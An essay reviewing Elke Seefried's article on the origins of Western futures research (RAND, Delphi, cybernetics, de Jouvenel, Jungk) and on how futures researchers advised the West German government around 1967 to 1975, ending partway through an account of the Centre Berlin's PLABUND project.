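# Elke Seefried's "Steering the Future" and the history of Western futures research as expertise

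## What the article asks and what it means by expertise

Futures research is the attempt to think about, forecast and plan the future by scientific means. It became a distinct field in the United States and Western Europe in the late 1950s and 1960s, and the broader name "futures studies" prevailed during the 1970s. Engineers, physicists, mathematicians, political scientists and philosophers all contributed. They disagreed about a great deal, but they all believed that many futures are possible, which is why the name uses the plural, and that people can study them in advance and, within limits, choose among them. Governments also took an interest, especially in the 1960s, when planning was popular with politicians well outside the communist bloc.

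In *Steering the future*, the German historian Elke Seefried (2013) asks where Western futures research came from and what happened when a government tried to use its knowledge. The twelve-page article appeared in the *European Journal of Futures Research*, so its first readers were probably futures researchers more than historians. The journal accepted it in October 2013, put it online on 4 December and assigned it to its 2014 volume. It is open access, under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the text if they credit the author.

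The article draws on a much larger work, Seefried's habilitation thesis, the second large thesis that German scholars write to qualify for a professorship. According to *Futures*, a project description from the Institute for Contemporary History, her employer at the time, she began the research at the University of Augsburg in 2008/09 and finished it at the institute in early 2013. She received her habilitation in Munich that summer and submitted the article in September, often citing the thesis in it for detail. She now holds a chair at RWTH Aachen University, according to Berghahn Books, her English-language publisher.

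Seefried opens with Olaf Helmer, a German-born mathematician at the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that grew through US military contracts. In 1967 Helmer wrote that planners were giving up "haphazard intuitive gambles" for sober analysis, and that the future no longer looked unique or inevitable. Two years later the West German Social Democrats, then partners in a coalition government, declared in a programme that science now made it possible to look ahead, prevent undesirable developments and start desirable ones. The two statements sound very much alike, and Seefried asks whether futures research and government were actually connected. She asks whether futures researchers advised governments, which kinds of knowledge officials used, and with what effect. Half of the article covers how the field emerged, and the other half covers what governments did with its knowledge.

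Seefried argues that most futures researchers of the 1960s believed they could plan and make the future with modern, rational methods, an attitude she calls *Machbarkeitsdenken*, or feasibility thinking. This attitude grew, though only "partly", into a "euphoria of steering", the certainty that whole social systems can be forecast and controlled. The field also worried about the risks of technology. In the early 1970s it lost this confidence, and one of several reasons was that attempts to use futures research in government went badly.

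In her German lecture *Zukünfte*, Seefried (2017) says that confidence first began to weaken around 1970, before the oil crisis of 1973. If that is right, the oil crisis cannot have started the decline. But the same reasoning limits her own explanation, because an advisory project that was still in good standing in 1970 cannot have started the decline either and can at most have made it worse.

### Expertise

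Following Thomas Saretzki, Seefried defines expertise as "informed, though not necessarily scientific, knowledge" linked to political decisions and to solving relevant social problems. On this definition, an engineer's forecast of city traffic becomes expertise once a planning office has a decision to make with it. An official's feel for how a ministry works can also qualify, although no university teaches it. The knowledge doesn't have to be correct, and no one has to act on it, so the definition suits a historian who wants to study advice that failed.

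The word "link" is vague. Some futures researchers, mainly on the political left, wrote for citizens and social movements and kept away from ministries. Their work addressed social problems but affected political decisions only through public opinion. Seefried gives them little room in her account of advice, which is reasonable in a study of government, but this doesn't mean they had no political influence.

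Seefried adds to this definition a premise from the sociology of science, that scientific knowledge never enters politics unchanged. Suppose a research team builds a computer model of a city. The team writes a report on the model, an official condenses the report into a memorandum, and a minister hears two sentences about it in a meeting. At each step somebody selects and translates with some purpose in mind. In *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, her later book on the field, Seefried concludes that historians have to study the channels through which expertise travels as well as the use politicians make of it. Politicians also influence researchers, who adjust what they offer to what politicians seem to want. Seefried follows newer theories that look for a similar two-way exchange between science and the press and public, whereas older theories pictured science trickling down to lay people.

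This seems right, but if knowledge always changes on its way into government, the change alone cannot explain a failure, because some advice changes and still proves useful. To explain a particular failure, a historian has to show who misunderstood whom, and about what.

### Cybernetics and systems analysis

According to Seefried, futures researchers took most of their new methods from cybernetics, the study of communication, feedback and control in machines, organisms and societies. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener launched the field in 1948 with *Cybernetics*, which uses the house thermostat to explain feedback. Someone sets a desired temperature. If the house is colder than that, the device opens the damper or sends more oil to the furnace, and if the house is warmer, it cuts the supply. The result of each action comes back as information and governs the next one. Engineers call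 this feedback negative because it opposes whatever the system is already doing. Peter Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, describes it as a causal circle in which each action is meant to reduce the error left by the last. Wiener warns that a badly designed thermostat may make the temperature swing violently up and down.

Wiener found the same pattern in the governor of a steam engine, in the steering gear of a ship and in a hand reaching for a cigarette. This breadth was attractive because if living things, machines and societies all run on flows of information, one science might cover them all, and what works for a furnace might work for a city. But a thermostat works because the household has agreed on a temperature, a thermometer can read the actual one, and the furnace reliably changes it. In a city, people disagree about the goal, many of the things they care about have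 no instrument to measure them, and nobody is quite sure what effect interventions will have.

A thermostat corrects errors without foreseeing anything. Wiener did discuss prediction in the same book, as a branch of statistics that estimates the next value of a series from its past values. But he acknowledged that the past does not always determine what comes next. His example was a streetcar, which may turn either way at a switch.

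Futures researchers hoped to go further. Seefried explains in the lecture that they wanted to reproduce a system in a model, including its internal and external feedback loops, and then simulate the consequences of a decision before anyone made it in reality. She adds that this more or less equated people with machines, a problem hardly anyone at the time thought much about.

Systems analysis turned these ideas into a tool for decision-makers. RAND, where the method took shape, described it in 1963 as dealing with the "complex problem of choice among alternative future systems", under large uncertainty. Operations research, an older method from the Second World War, helped commanders get the best performance out of equipment they already had, for example by working out how an air force should fly its present bombers. Systems analysis was needed to decide what the air force should have in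 ten years' time, and whether that should be bombers at all. RAND conceded that in such cases it is as hard to decide what ought to be done as to work out how to do it. Deciding what ought to be done is partly a question of values, which a computer cannot settle.

### Koselleck and the open future

Seefried notes at the start of her historical account that people already saw the future as open before the 1950s. She draws on Reinhart Koselleck, the German historian whose essays of the 1970s made past ideas of the future a subject for historians.

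Koselleck uses the term "space of experience" for the past as people carry it with them in the present, including what they know from earlier generations and from institutions. The "horizon of expectation" is the future as they picture it now, with their hopes, fears and calculations. His example of how the two connect is Turgot, a minister of Louis XVI of France. Turgot knew that Charles I of England had been executed more than a century earlier, and he urged reforms on Louis to spare him the same fate.

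Koselleck argues that experience and expectation have moved apart in modern times. Two hundred years ago, up to 80 percent of the people in many parts of Europe lived in a peasant world that followed the cycle of nature and depended on the harvest. As expectations drew away from all previous experience, people began to see their own age as a new one. Seefried draws on this account to describe a change around 1800, in what Koselleck called the "saddle period," when Christian expectations of salvation lost ground to belief in worldly progress, prophecy gave way to prognosis, and people had room to plan.

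Historians dispute the date. Seefried (2023) reports two objections in *Geschichte der Zukunft*, a survey of research on the history of the future. Ruling dynasties of the sixteenth century already talked about security in terms of preventing future dangers, and the concept of risk comes from Mediterranean sea trade in the High Middle Ages. Both are fair objections to a sharp break, but they barely affect the article's argument. According to Seefried, what was new after 1945 was the claim to have scientific methods for studying the future as a whole, which would be just as new even if medieval merchants already reckoned with risk.

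Koselleck's essay also raises a difficulty for futures research. He writes that a forecast gets its probability in the first place from past conditions, but he also argues that people in modern times base their expectations less and less on the past. So the societies that most want forecasts may have the least to base them on. He adds that whoever makes a prognosis has already changed the situation it came from. A planner who hopes to prevent what he predicts makes forecasts in order to bring about such a change, but the change also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether he was right.

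### The evidence and its limits

Seefried's account of government advice relies mainly on the German Federal Archives in Koblenz, which hold the papers of the Federal Chancellery and the ministries. She also uses board minutes from the Centre Berlin, the institute her main case focuses on, and private papers, including those of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the Chancellery's head of planning Reimut Jochimsen and the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel. Her published sources include RAND papers, futures journals, party programmes and the news magazine *Der Spiegel*.

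From files like these, a historian can learn what officials and advisers wrote to each other and when, including who commissioned a study, what the researchers promised, what objections came back and who stopped the money. The files are poor evidence for telephone conversations, how much of a report a minister read, and motives that nobody wanted on paper. An official about to drop a contractor has more reason to record the contractor's faults than the ministry's. Nor can a memorandum settle whether a model would have worked with more time. Interviews might have helped with some of this. The article's notes cite none, though Seefried talked to participants such as Peter Menke-Glückert and Nigel Calder for the later book.

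Seefried's documents need careful reading, as two examples show. She takes one official's warm praise of the Centre Berlin, from November 1970, second-hand from a paper that someone else wrote in May 1973, when the government side had already become dissatisfied with the work. She also quotes a line about a "wealth of possible futures" from the Centre's 1968 founding brochure to show what the Centre stood for. In the notes to her book, however, she credits that passage to Robert Jungk, whom she places on the left of the field, among the opponents of technical forecasting. Although the Centre chose to print the line, it is weaker evidence of what the Centre's own leaders thought than it seemed in 2013.

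Government files cannot support Seefried's larger claim, that many futures researchers lost confidence, because it concerns a whole profession. For that she depends on what the researchers published and on a historical literature that was thin at the time. Seefried notes that historians had hardly studied the subject until the early 2000s. The existing histories came mostly from practitioners, such as Edward Cornish's 1977 introduction for the World Future Society and Wendell Bell's *Foundations of Futures Studies*. She rightly calls this inside view fruitful, since the insiders knew the people and the methods. But they were also explaining their own discipline to newcomers, which made it awkward to dwell on its failures. Among historians, she could build on essays by Alexander Schmidt-Gernig on the Western networks and by Jenny Andersson on Sweden and the international debate, as well as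 two earlier essays of her own. Seefried recalls that even when the German edition of her book came out in 2015, it was "largely treading terra incognita".

The article's title refers to "Western" futures research, but its evidence is narrower. The half on the field's origins covers the United States, France and West Germany, while the cases of advice to government are all West German, as Seefried announces in the abstract. She gives a reason to doubt that West Germany was typical. In the lecture, she says that many West German futures researchers were especially impressed by American research and its computer models, probably because the large-scale science of the Nazi years had left them no planning tradition of their own to draw on. If they trusted the models more than researchers elsewhere did, they may also have been more disappointed, and what happened in Bonn would then be an uncertain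 guide to what happened in Washington, Paris or London.

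## How futures research formed in the United States and Western Europe, 1945 to 1968

Seefried traces the methods of futures research back to operations research, which mathematicians developed during the Second World War for Britain's Royal Navy and for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran American war research. After 1945, with the atomic bomb built and the Cold War beginning, the US government continued to fund what historians call Big Science, research projects that employed hundreds or thousands of scientists and technicians from many disciplines.

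In *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, the historian Jenny Andersson (2012) traces RAND's attempts at prediction to the war years, when scientists tried to work out the patterns of incoming enemy aircraft. The researchers soon turned to nuclear war between two superpowers. Nobody had experienced such a war, so records of past wars were of limited help, and RAND needed other ways to think about it.

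One of RAND's methods was game theory, which describes a conflict as a set of options for each side and a payoff for every combination of choices. An analyst can then ask what each side should do, given that the other side is calculating too. In a war game, by contrast, people play commanders or governments and react to each other's moves. In a 1967 paper quoted in the Institute for the Future's *Our Future History*, Olaf Helmer wrote that this was useful because a specialist who faces an intelligent opponent has to consider things he would normally ignore. Herman Kahn, the best-known of the war gamers, made a bolder claim in 1957, when he and Irwin Mann wrote that a realistic war game might predict at least some aspects of the future "quite accurately". RAND also used systems analysis and Delphi, a procedure for collecting expert opinions.

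### A Delphi forecast, round by round

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made Delphi famous. Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of these, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the French political thinker Bertrand de Jouvenel and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart. The experts did not debate face to face, because Gordon and Helmer wanted to weaken the pull of the majority and people's reluctance to drop an opinion they have stated in public.

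The science panel's forecast about drugs that change personality shows how the procedure worked. In the first round, the panel listed inventions that they considered urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items, one of which was the popular use of "personality control drugs". In the second round, each expert spread probabilities for each item over a series of periods running to 2013 and beyond. From these, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance of having happened.

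The panel's dates for the drugs varied widely. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people had understood the question differently, so for the third round they reworded it to specify widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs with specific psychological effects. They also asked anyone who gave an unusually early or late date to explain why. In the fourth round they told the panel that the majority expected such use by 2000, and that a minority expected it much later because research had barely begun and hostile public reactions would cause delays. The panel's answers changed as follows:

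| Round | Median year | Middle half of the answers | Questionnaires returned by the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2050 | 1984 to 2050 | 11 |
| 3 | 2000 | 1980 to 2033 | 18 |
| 4 | 1983 | 1980 to 2000 | 23 |

The spread of the estimates fell from 66 years to 20, and the median moved 17 years earlier even though the last questionnaire passed on only reasons for a later date. Gordon and Helmer could only guess that the sharper wording had narrowed the range, and they were even less sure why the median had shifted. Almost half of the panel answered just one of the four questionnaires, and twice as many people replied in the last round as in the second, so much of the movement may have come from new respondents rather than from people changing their minds.

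Across all the questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated on four of the panels, the typical spread of answers shrank to about five eighths of its original size. The panelists agreed more closely, but their forecasts were not necessarily more accurate. When Gordon and Helmer combined the panels' forecasts into a picture of 1984, it included a permanent base on the Moon.

Andersson writes that in Delphi, convergence of opinion "translated into accuracy of prediction". That seems fair to how enthusiasts promoted the method, but less fair to the 1964 study, in which Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the forecasts were reliable and called their undertaking "mildly successful". (She also writes that a quarter of the experts thought nuclear war highly probable. This is probably a misreading, since Gordon and Helmer give 25 percent as the panel's median estimate of the chance of another major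 war within 25 years.) By 1967 Helmer's confidence had grown much faster than the evidence, and he was promising to handle social and political problems "as confidently as we do with problems in physics and chemistry".

Gordon and Helmer also addressed the problem that a forecast can change what it forecasts, which Koselleck later treated as a difficulty for all prognosis. One panellist had objected that stating an event's probability is circular if the statement itself affects the event. They answered mathematically. Let *f(x)* be the probability of an event once a forecaster has announced a probability of *x*. Suppose that the chance of a war would be 30 percent without any announcement, and that governments lower the real risk by five percentage points for every ten points of announced risk. Then *f(x)* = 0.3 − 0.5*x*, and a forecaster who announces 20 percent is right, because 0.3 − 0.5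 × 0.2 = 0.2. As long as *f* has no sudden jumps, at least one such number exists, so an honest forecast is logically possible. But to find the number, the forecaster has to know how governments will react, which is probably harder than the original question. Gordon and Helmer also admitted that an expert might be tempted to "play politics" with an answer.

### Where the idea of a discipline came from

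Seefried argues that think tanks like RAND supplied only the methods. She traces the idea of a discipline devoted to the future to exchanges between American and European intellectuals, whose central forum was the Congress for Cultural Freedom. This international organisation of anti-communist intellectuals, scientists and politicians defended liberal capitalism but also favoured planning and reform. The CIA secretly backed it. Warner (1995) writes in *Origins of the Congress of Cultural Freedom, 1949-50*, a history on the agency's website, that many people consider the Congress one of the CIA's more daring and effective covert operations of the Cold War.

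Andersson has traced the funding through the archives of the Ford Foundation, which worked closely with the Congress. She places the origin of forecasting as a tool of world politics in two Congress seminars, in Milan in 1955 and on Rhodes in 1956. De Jouvenel apparently met Waldemar Nielsen, who ran Ford's social science programme, on Rhodes. De Jouvenel had advocated a planned economy between the wars and had moved in French fascist circles, but by then he was a pro-American liberal who worried that the state was growing out of control. The two men planned a project on the future of democratic institutions, which became Futuribles. Andersson dates the grant request to 1962, but de Jouvenel was already writing about "the Nielsen project" in his notebook in August 1960.

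Ford wanted a liberal alternative to the long-term planning that was spreading in the Third World under Marxist influence, and it sent de Jouvenel to Poona in India to open a second office. He soon lost interest in the country studies and became absorbed in the question of what anyone can know about the future. He developed his main book, *The Art of Conjecture* (1964), from two reports that he gave to Congress seminars in 1962 and 1963. Officials at Ford complained that he had strayed from the point, and in 1967 they let the grant expire. Ford paid for the network but didn't get the ideas it wanted, which is a good reason not to infer the content of futures research from its funding.

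The sociologist Daniel Bell also connected people in the network. He sat on the board of Futuribles and introduced de Jouvenel to the forecasters at RAND. He also chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, a working group that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences set up in 1964, whose members included Kahn and the anthropologist Margaret Mead. Helmer fled Germany for Britain in 1934 and moved to the United States in 1937, Seefried writes, bringing with him the logical empiricism of Berlin philosophers, who wanted to ground all knowledge in observation and logic. By 1968 the field had institutes of its own, including the Centre Berlin and the Institute for the Future, which Bell and researchers from RAND founded as a "civilian RAND".

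The Congress for Cultural Freedom often sponsored new kinds of expertise. Aronova (2012), in *The Congress for Cultural Freedom, Minerva, and the Quest for Instituting "Science Studies"*, describes how it used study groups, conferences and its journal *Minerva* to promote the study of science as a politically relevant field at about the same time. But futurology does not appear to have originated there, since the political scientist Ossip Flechtheim coined the word in the 1940s, before the Congress existed. Flechtheim was a Ukrainian-born Marxist living in exile in New York, and his case fits Seefried's broader claim that the idea arose as people and knowledge crossed the Atlantic.

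RAND's researchers also thought about theory, so the claim that RAND supplied only methods is a little too strong. Gordon and Helmer hoped that Delphi might eventually lead to a real theory of the developments it forecast, and they cite a 1959 essay in which Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher discussed what counts as knowledge in the "inexact sciences". But they were thinking about better planning, and it was mostly others who wanted a new discipline.

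### Three shared convictions

Seefried finds that everyone who helped found the field shared three convictions. They believed that technological, scientific and social change was speeding up, making knowledge of the past less and less useful for future problems. They believed that science was also providing the tools to master this change, above all the computer and cybernetics, and that many futures were possible.

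The belief that change was accelerating was common on both sides of the Atlantic. Gaston Berger, who ran French higher education in the 1950s, argued that society was moving so fast that it had to look ahead to avoid danger. Gordon and Helmer biased their first questionnaire toward the same belief by telling the science panel that innovation was getting faster and that inventions were being put to use sooner.

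The first conviction makes the second harder to act on because forecasts, as Koselleck noted, draw on past conditions. Delphi was one way around this, since it used expert judgement instead of data. But experts also learn from experience, and Gordon and Helmer conceded that their study could cover only events that people could extrapolate from the present, not surprises.

Seefried considers the belief in many futures the most important of the three. De Jouvenel gave it a name around 1960, when he combined the French words for "future" and "possible" into *futuribles*. He defined these as "those descendants from the present state that now seem to us possible", in the wording Seefried quotes. The definition excludes futures that people can only imagine. A city on Mars by next Christmas isn't a futurible, because nobody can describe a course of events that leads there from today. The set of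 futuribles keeps changing, since each decision closes off some futures and opens others. De Jouvenel held that there can be no real knowledge of the future, because there are no facts about it yet. But people can ask which possible future they want and try to bring it about.

During the Cold War, the plural "futures" also had a political meaning. Orthodox Marxists taught that history was heading for communism, which meant that there was only one future and the party knew what it was. Western governments in the 1960s wanted to plan too, and they needed to explain how their planning differed from their opponents'. A government that believed in many possible futures could plan for one of them without claiming that history required it.

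However, the Western side was less open than this suggests. Andersson calls American forecasting a form of modernization theory, the doctrine that all societies pass through the same stages of development toward becoming like the industrial West. That is also close to a single future. Activists in Mankind 2000, an international group around the writer Robert Jungk, noticed this. Andersson's account of the group quotes a complaint that poor countries could apparently hope only to catch up with the present of the rich ones. Flechtheim thought both blocs were totalitarian and wanted to take the future away from both, so he did not see the plural "futures" as a defence of the West.

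### Three approaches

The founders agreed on little beyond these convictions, and Seefried sorts them into three approaches. The empirical-positivistic approach dominated the 1960s. Its followers believed that knowledge comes from observation and measurement, and most were behaviourists, who study what people do and leave aside what they think or feel. They extrapolated trends, wrote scenarios and ran computer simulations for governments and other large organisations. In her later book, Seefried counts Helmer, Kahn and the West German Karl Steinbuch among them, and in the article she also includes Heinz Hermann Koelle, the aerospace engineer who ran the Centre Berlin. Gordon and Helmer reasoned this way when they suggested treating a panel of experts as a measuring instrument, in which each expert has a certain distribution of errors.

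De Jouvenel and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker regarded what a good future would be as a question for philosophy and history. Seefried calls their approach normative-ontological. Following Aristotle, they regarded thinking about the future as an art that depends on the practitioner's skill, so they avoided the terms "futures research" and "futurology". De Jouvenel spoke of conjecture, and von Weizsäcker of *Mellontik*, from the Greek for what is coming. De Jouvenel still argued that forecasters should state the grounds of their predictions, so that others could criticise them while there was time to act. Otherwise, people could only set one opinion against another and wait for events to decide between them. He wrote for statesmen and also for citizens, who he hoped would learn to detect troubles before they arose.

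The critical-emancipatory approach belonged to the political left. Jungk, Flechtheim and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung were close to Critical Theory, a school of Marxist social philosophy that rejects the idea of a neutral observer and holds that researchers are part of the society they study and should help people free themselves from its constraints. Jungk had attacked the American faith in technology in a bestseller of 1952. In the 1960s he became more hopeful and looked forward to a "new man" who would create his own future. He later developed the future workshop, in which ordinary people discuss a social problem, collect ideas for solving it and then examine whether the ideas would work. The approach was aimed at the critical public and the new social movements. Mankind 2000 claimed in its statement that government departments, the military and large corporations had ordered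 and financed at least four fifths of all work on the future, and Jungk's circle did not want to add to that work.

### Where the lines blur

The three approaches differed most clearly in their members' disputes, but they also shared people and methods. Jungk, who reported on the futurists' conferences for the newspaper *Die Zeit*, compared the forecasters to cowboys in a new Wild West. De Jouvenel told American game theorists that they were narrowing the future down to a handful of predictable outcomes, yet he had also been one of Gordon and Helmer's respondents, and they thanked him for being particularly helpful. Seefried notes that Jungk's workshops were something like a cross between brainstorming and Delphi, so the left came to use a method from RAND. Von Weizsäcker's researchers used computer simulations to study nuclear war.

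There were value judgements at RAND as well. Gordon and Helmer asked their automation panel how effective and desirable each of ten remedies for unemployment would be, and how likely governments were to adopt it. The three sets of answers were highly correlated. Governments may tend to adopt good policies, but it seems at least as likely that the experts' wishes had influenced their forecasts, as a philosopher of de Jouvenel's kind would have expected. Bell is also hard to classify. He worked with the forecasters, but Andersson points out that he wasn't interested in prediction for its own sake and wanted to give policymakers a clearer view of their alternatives.

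Andersson divides the field in two. One side believed that the future already existed in outline and that science could find traces of it, while the other believed that people had yet to create it through imagination and will. This division captures the political fight between the forecasters and their critics better than Seefried's scheme does. But it has no good place for de Jouvenel, who is too important to leave out. Andersson describes him as the middleman between RAND and Europe. Seefried's three approaches are a good guide to what futures researchers thought knowledge was and whom they hoped to influence, but a poor guide to their methods, which they borrowed freely from each other.

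It is less clear that all three approaches shared the feasibility thinking that Seefried finds in the field. Her term combines two beliefs, that people can make the future and that they should use modern, rational methods to do it. Kahn comes close to holding both. Jungk strongly held the first, and in the 1960s he was open to planning, but he wanted citizens to do it and distrusted the experts who had the methods. De Jouvenel believed in choosing among futures and reasoning carefully about them. But he denied that anyone could know the future, and he feared the state, which would have to do the steering, so "feasibility" describes him poorly. Seefried's claim holds for the empirical-positivistic approach. Nearly everyone in politics thinks deliberate action can improve the future, and her claim holds for the other approaches only in that weak sense.

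Seefried qualifies the claim by noting that the field was not endlessly optimistic, since futurists also saw the risks of modernity and of rapid change. Andersson goes further and argues that even the forecasters of the 1950s and early 1960s, who were convinced that they could control the future scientifically, acted out of fear of threats they could not foresee. The RAND study supports her. Gordon and Helmer called a 20 percent chance of another major war within 25 years "clearly intolerable", and they warned of mass unemployment through automation and of the misuse of genetic engineering. They concluded that someone had to forecast better and act sooner. So the founders' confidence depended on believing that their tools would work, rather than that the future would be pleasant. In the late 1960s, the West German government gave some futures researchers a chance to try those tools.

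## How futures researchers advised the West German government, 1967 to 1975

In the 1950s most West German politicians distrusted planning because it reminded them of the controlled economy under the Nazis and, above all, of communist East Germany. This changed in the mid-1960s. The long boom gave governments money for reforms, and tensions with the East began to ease. After a short recession in 1966, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats adopted Keynesian policy, in which the state steers total demand by spending more in a slump and less in a boom. The economy soon recovered. In her German book, Seefried writes that all parties credited the policy with the recovery, although research has not confirmed that it was decisive. Planning may therefore have gained much of its prestige from a recovery it did not cause.

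Planning had supporters across the political spectrum. In *Plan und Planung*, Seefried and Hoffmann (2018) quote Gerhard Stoltenberg, the Christian Democratic research minister, who said in 1968 that scepticism about planning had partly turned into "planning euphoria", so the phrase dates from the period itself. Lukas shows in *Die Praxis der Theorie* (2022) that followers of the right-wing jurist Carl Schmitt also wanted planning, because they expected it to protect the sovereignty of the state. In their 1969 programme, the Social Democrats called for futures research by name and complained that it hardly existed in West Germany.

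The Federal Chancellery was known as old-fashioned. *Der Spiegel* reported that the Chancellery's photocopier and the intercom in the chancellor's outer office were broken. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger set up a small planning staff there in 1967. Early in 1969, at the urging of the Social Democrat Horst Ehmke, the government added the Project Group for Government and Administrative Reform, a panel of officials who were to propose better coordination between ministries. When Willy Brandt became chancellor that autumn, Ehmke became head of the Chancellery, enlarged the planning staff into a department and chose Reimut Jochimsen, a young economics professor, to run it.

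Jochimsen wanted to plan in every field of policy, 5 to 15 years ahead, but he started with a much simpler survey of the ministries' projects. From early 1970 each ministry filled in a monthly data sheet listing its politically important projects for the next six months. The department entered the data into a computer and sent the results to all the ministries. It hoped to develop the list into a rolling four-year programme and eventually into one covering 12 to 15 years. The ministries lacked the methods to do this, but some futures researchers were confident that they had them.

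### The public, the minister and the contract

The critical-emancipatory futurists mostly addressed the public. Robert Jungk planned an exhibition of peaceful futures, "A World at Peace", for London in 1964. The plan failed, but with Johan Galtung's support he set up Mankind 2000, partly a circle of experts and partly a social movement. The World Future Studies Federation grew out of it in the early 1970s. At the Technical University in Berlin, Jungk and his assistant Norbert Müllert divided his future workshops into phases of criticism, utopia and practical steps. Participants relied on what they knew about their own district, and local groups used the method most.

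Jungk was closer to government than this suggests. He helped found the Centre Berlin, which later worked for the Chancellery. Part of the founding text he wrote for it is a translation of Olaf Helmer, which explains why the line about a "wealth of possible futures" sounds like Helmer. Seefried thinks feasibility thinking influenced Jungk for a while. He did not publicly break with the technical forecasters until 1970.

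Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker wanted to advise ministers directly and used the press when he needed to pressure them. In 1967 he proposed a Max Planck Institute to study living conditions in the scientific and technical world, including food supply and nuclear deterrence. Stoltenberg backed him. But the heads of the large chemical companies BASF and Hoechst, who sat in the Max Planck Society's senate, objected that the society had always supported exact sciences. Seefried, like some newspapers at the time, believes they really feared research into subjects such as the effects of chemical fertilisers. Von Weizsäcker cut the planned research staff from about 60 to 15, and the senate approved the institute on condition that it took government commissions only in exceptional cases.

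The institute still completed one study of direct interest to the government, on the consequences and prevention of war. The economist Horst Afheldt and his team divided West Germany into squares and used a computer model to estimate deaths, injuries and the loss of housing and industry in four kinds of nuclear war: a local battle, an attempt to conquer the country, an attempt to destroy it, and a war within a larger one between the blocs. They concluded that West Germany had no defence in any of the four, and would not get one in the next decade. They also varied the hit rates of new weapons, such as missiles that shoot down other missiles, between 8 and 100 percent, and found that further arms development could destabilise deterrence.

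Afheldt then described three possible world orders, in words rather than numbers. A duopoly of superpowers was the most obvious, but the two would find it hard to maintain the balance between them and stop others catching up. A monopoly was hardly conceivable without a major war first. In the third, international organisations would secure peace and start disarmament. This was close to the *Weltinnenpolitik*, or world domestic policy, that von Weizsäcker had called for in 1963.

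Seefried remarks that the study's design made it unsurprising that it confirmed von Weizsäcker's theses. The group's definition of defence supports her. It included only the military ability to stop an enemy from carrying out a threat, and the group admitted that by this standard practically every industrial country was defenceless. But Afheldt called the third world order "implausible" because states would have to give up sovereignty, which he would hardly have written if he had only wanted to please his director. Von Weizsäcker was in touch with Brandt and his adviser Egon Bahr, who were both already pursuing détente. The study gave them arguments for a policy they had chosen, and Seefried does not show that it changed any decision.

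### The Centre Berlin and its warning system

The Centre Berlin opened in February 1968 without basic funding and depended on contracts. It hired researchers when it won commissions, so their number rose from eight in 1969 to fifteen in 1971, then fell to eleven in 1973. About a third of the Centre's members were engineers and only 5 percent were social scientists. Its chairman, Heinz Hermann Koelle, had worked on rockets with Wernher von Braun in the United States and taught space technology in Berlin. The Centre offered to model almost anything, including traffic, population and world government. Koelle also designed a model of the whole planet to measure the progress of civilisation, using 81 indicators in eight areas, including morality.

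The Berlin Simulation Model, or BESI, was more practical. Koelle and seven colleagues wanted to give the government of West Berlin early warning of trouble. They planned to divide the city into sectors and components and choose indicators to measure the state of each. Politicians would set a target for every indicator, a date for reaching it, and thresholds it should not cross. Koelle thought the mayor's policy statement could supply some of the targets once someone had broken it down into variables. The computer would give a warning if an indicator was likely to cross a threshold, and the planners could then simulate possible responses.

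In an invented example, planners choose the average journey to work as an indicator for transport. It takes 40 minutes, and they set a target of 30 minutes by 1980 and a warning threshold of 45. Over three years the average rises to 41, 42.5 and then 44 minutes. Another rise of 1.5 minutes would take it over the threshold, so the system gives a warning while there is still time to act. The planners then add a new underground line to the model. The modelled journey falls to 36 minutes, but the money has to come from the housing budget, and the number of families waiting for a flat crosses its own threshold.

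The model shows this conflict, but somebody still has to decide how many minutes on the train are worth a flat. The indicator could also mislead. If factories closed and people moved away, the roads would empty and the system would count the shorter journeys as progress.

Koelle said that capturing the state of a city completely was "primarily a question of the effort applied". Seefried objects that he badly underestimated social and political complexity, that policy statements are hard to quantify, and that experts who publish their findings change the society they are modelling. The example suggests that quantifying policy statements is the least serious of these problems. Turning a promise into a number is fairly easy, and the difficulty starts when two numbers conflict or people disagree about the target.

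Koelle recognised that the targets needed some basis. In 1971 he asked readers of the Centre's magazine to weigh social goals against each other in a survey modelled on Delphi. He hoped to find a system of values that a large part of society could act on. Of the 150 people who took part, 100 criticised the method or suggested improvements. By the third round, in 1972, the participants had on average 18 years of education, so they hardly represented the public. Koelle's team gave up the search for a common system of goals and reported only which goals participants named most often.

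BESI never got beyond its pilot phase. The Project Group and the Berlin government, which had funded it jointly, withdrew in stages in 1972 and 1974. The Project Group withdrew first according to the article, but Berlin did according to the book. By 1972 some critics within the Centre also thought that the quantitative warning system had limited use and should come second to qualitative work.

### Four researchers in four ministries

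Koelle had met Adolf Theis, a Chancellery official who chaired the Project Group. In 1970 Koelle gave the group a talk on how a systems engineer would reform government. Theis was delighted and called the Centre's work unique in West Germany. In April 1971 the Centre received a commission called PLABUND, on planning aids for the federal administration. It was worth two million marks according to the article, or two and a half million including the follow-up projects according to the book.

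PLABUND had three parts. ENIS dealt with energy data for the Economics Ministry, and ZIEBUV dealt with goals and data for transport planning. The core was EIPE, the Experimental Integrating Planning and Decision-making System, under the sociologist Helmut Klages. Its first design resembled Koelle's models, with a grid of goals and a simulation of alternative decisions. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who advised the Project Group, thought this design was unmanageable. The Centre and the Chancellery agreed to be "considerably more modest" and find out only what officials assumed about the world when they prepared decisions.

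The Centre placed two political scientists, a sociologist and a business graduate in four ministries as assistant officials for about three months. They observed their colleagues and interviewed them at length. They were to sort what they learned into categories, which would form the basis for an information system that all the ministries could share. The Centre wanted to reduce "non-rational" influences on administration and to help ministers fit the work of their officials into an overall policy.

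The officials had several objections. One section of the Chancellery predicted that inexperienced researchers would leave the real work to the civil servants. The Project Group doubted it was worth recording personal assumptions that changed whenever someone moved to another job. The Centre replied that officials did not want to share their background knowledge. This was probably true, and they had good reason, since a record of their discretion could help a minister reduce it.

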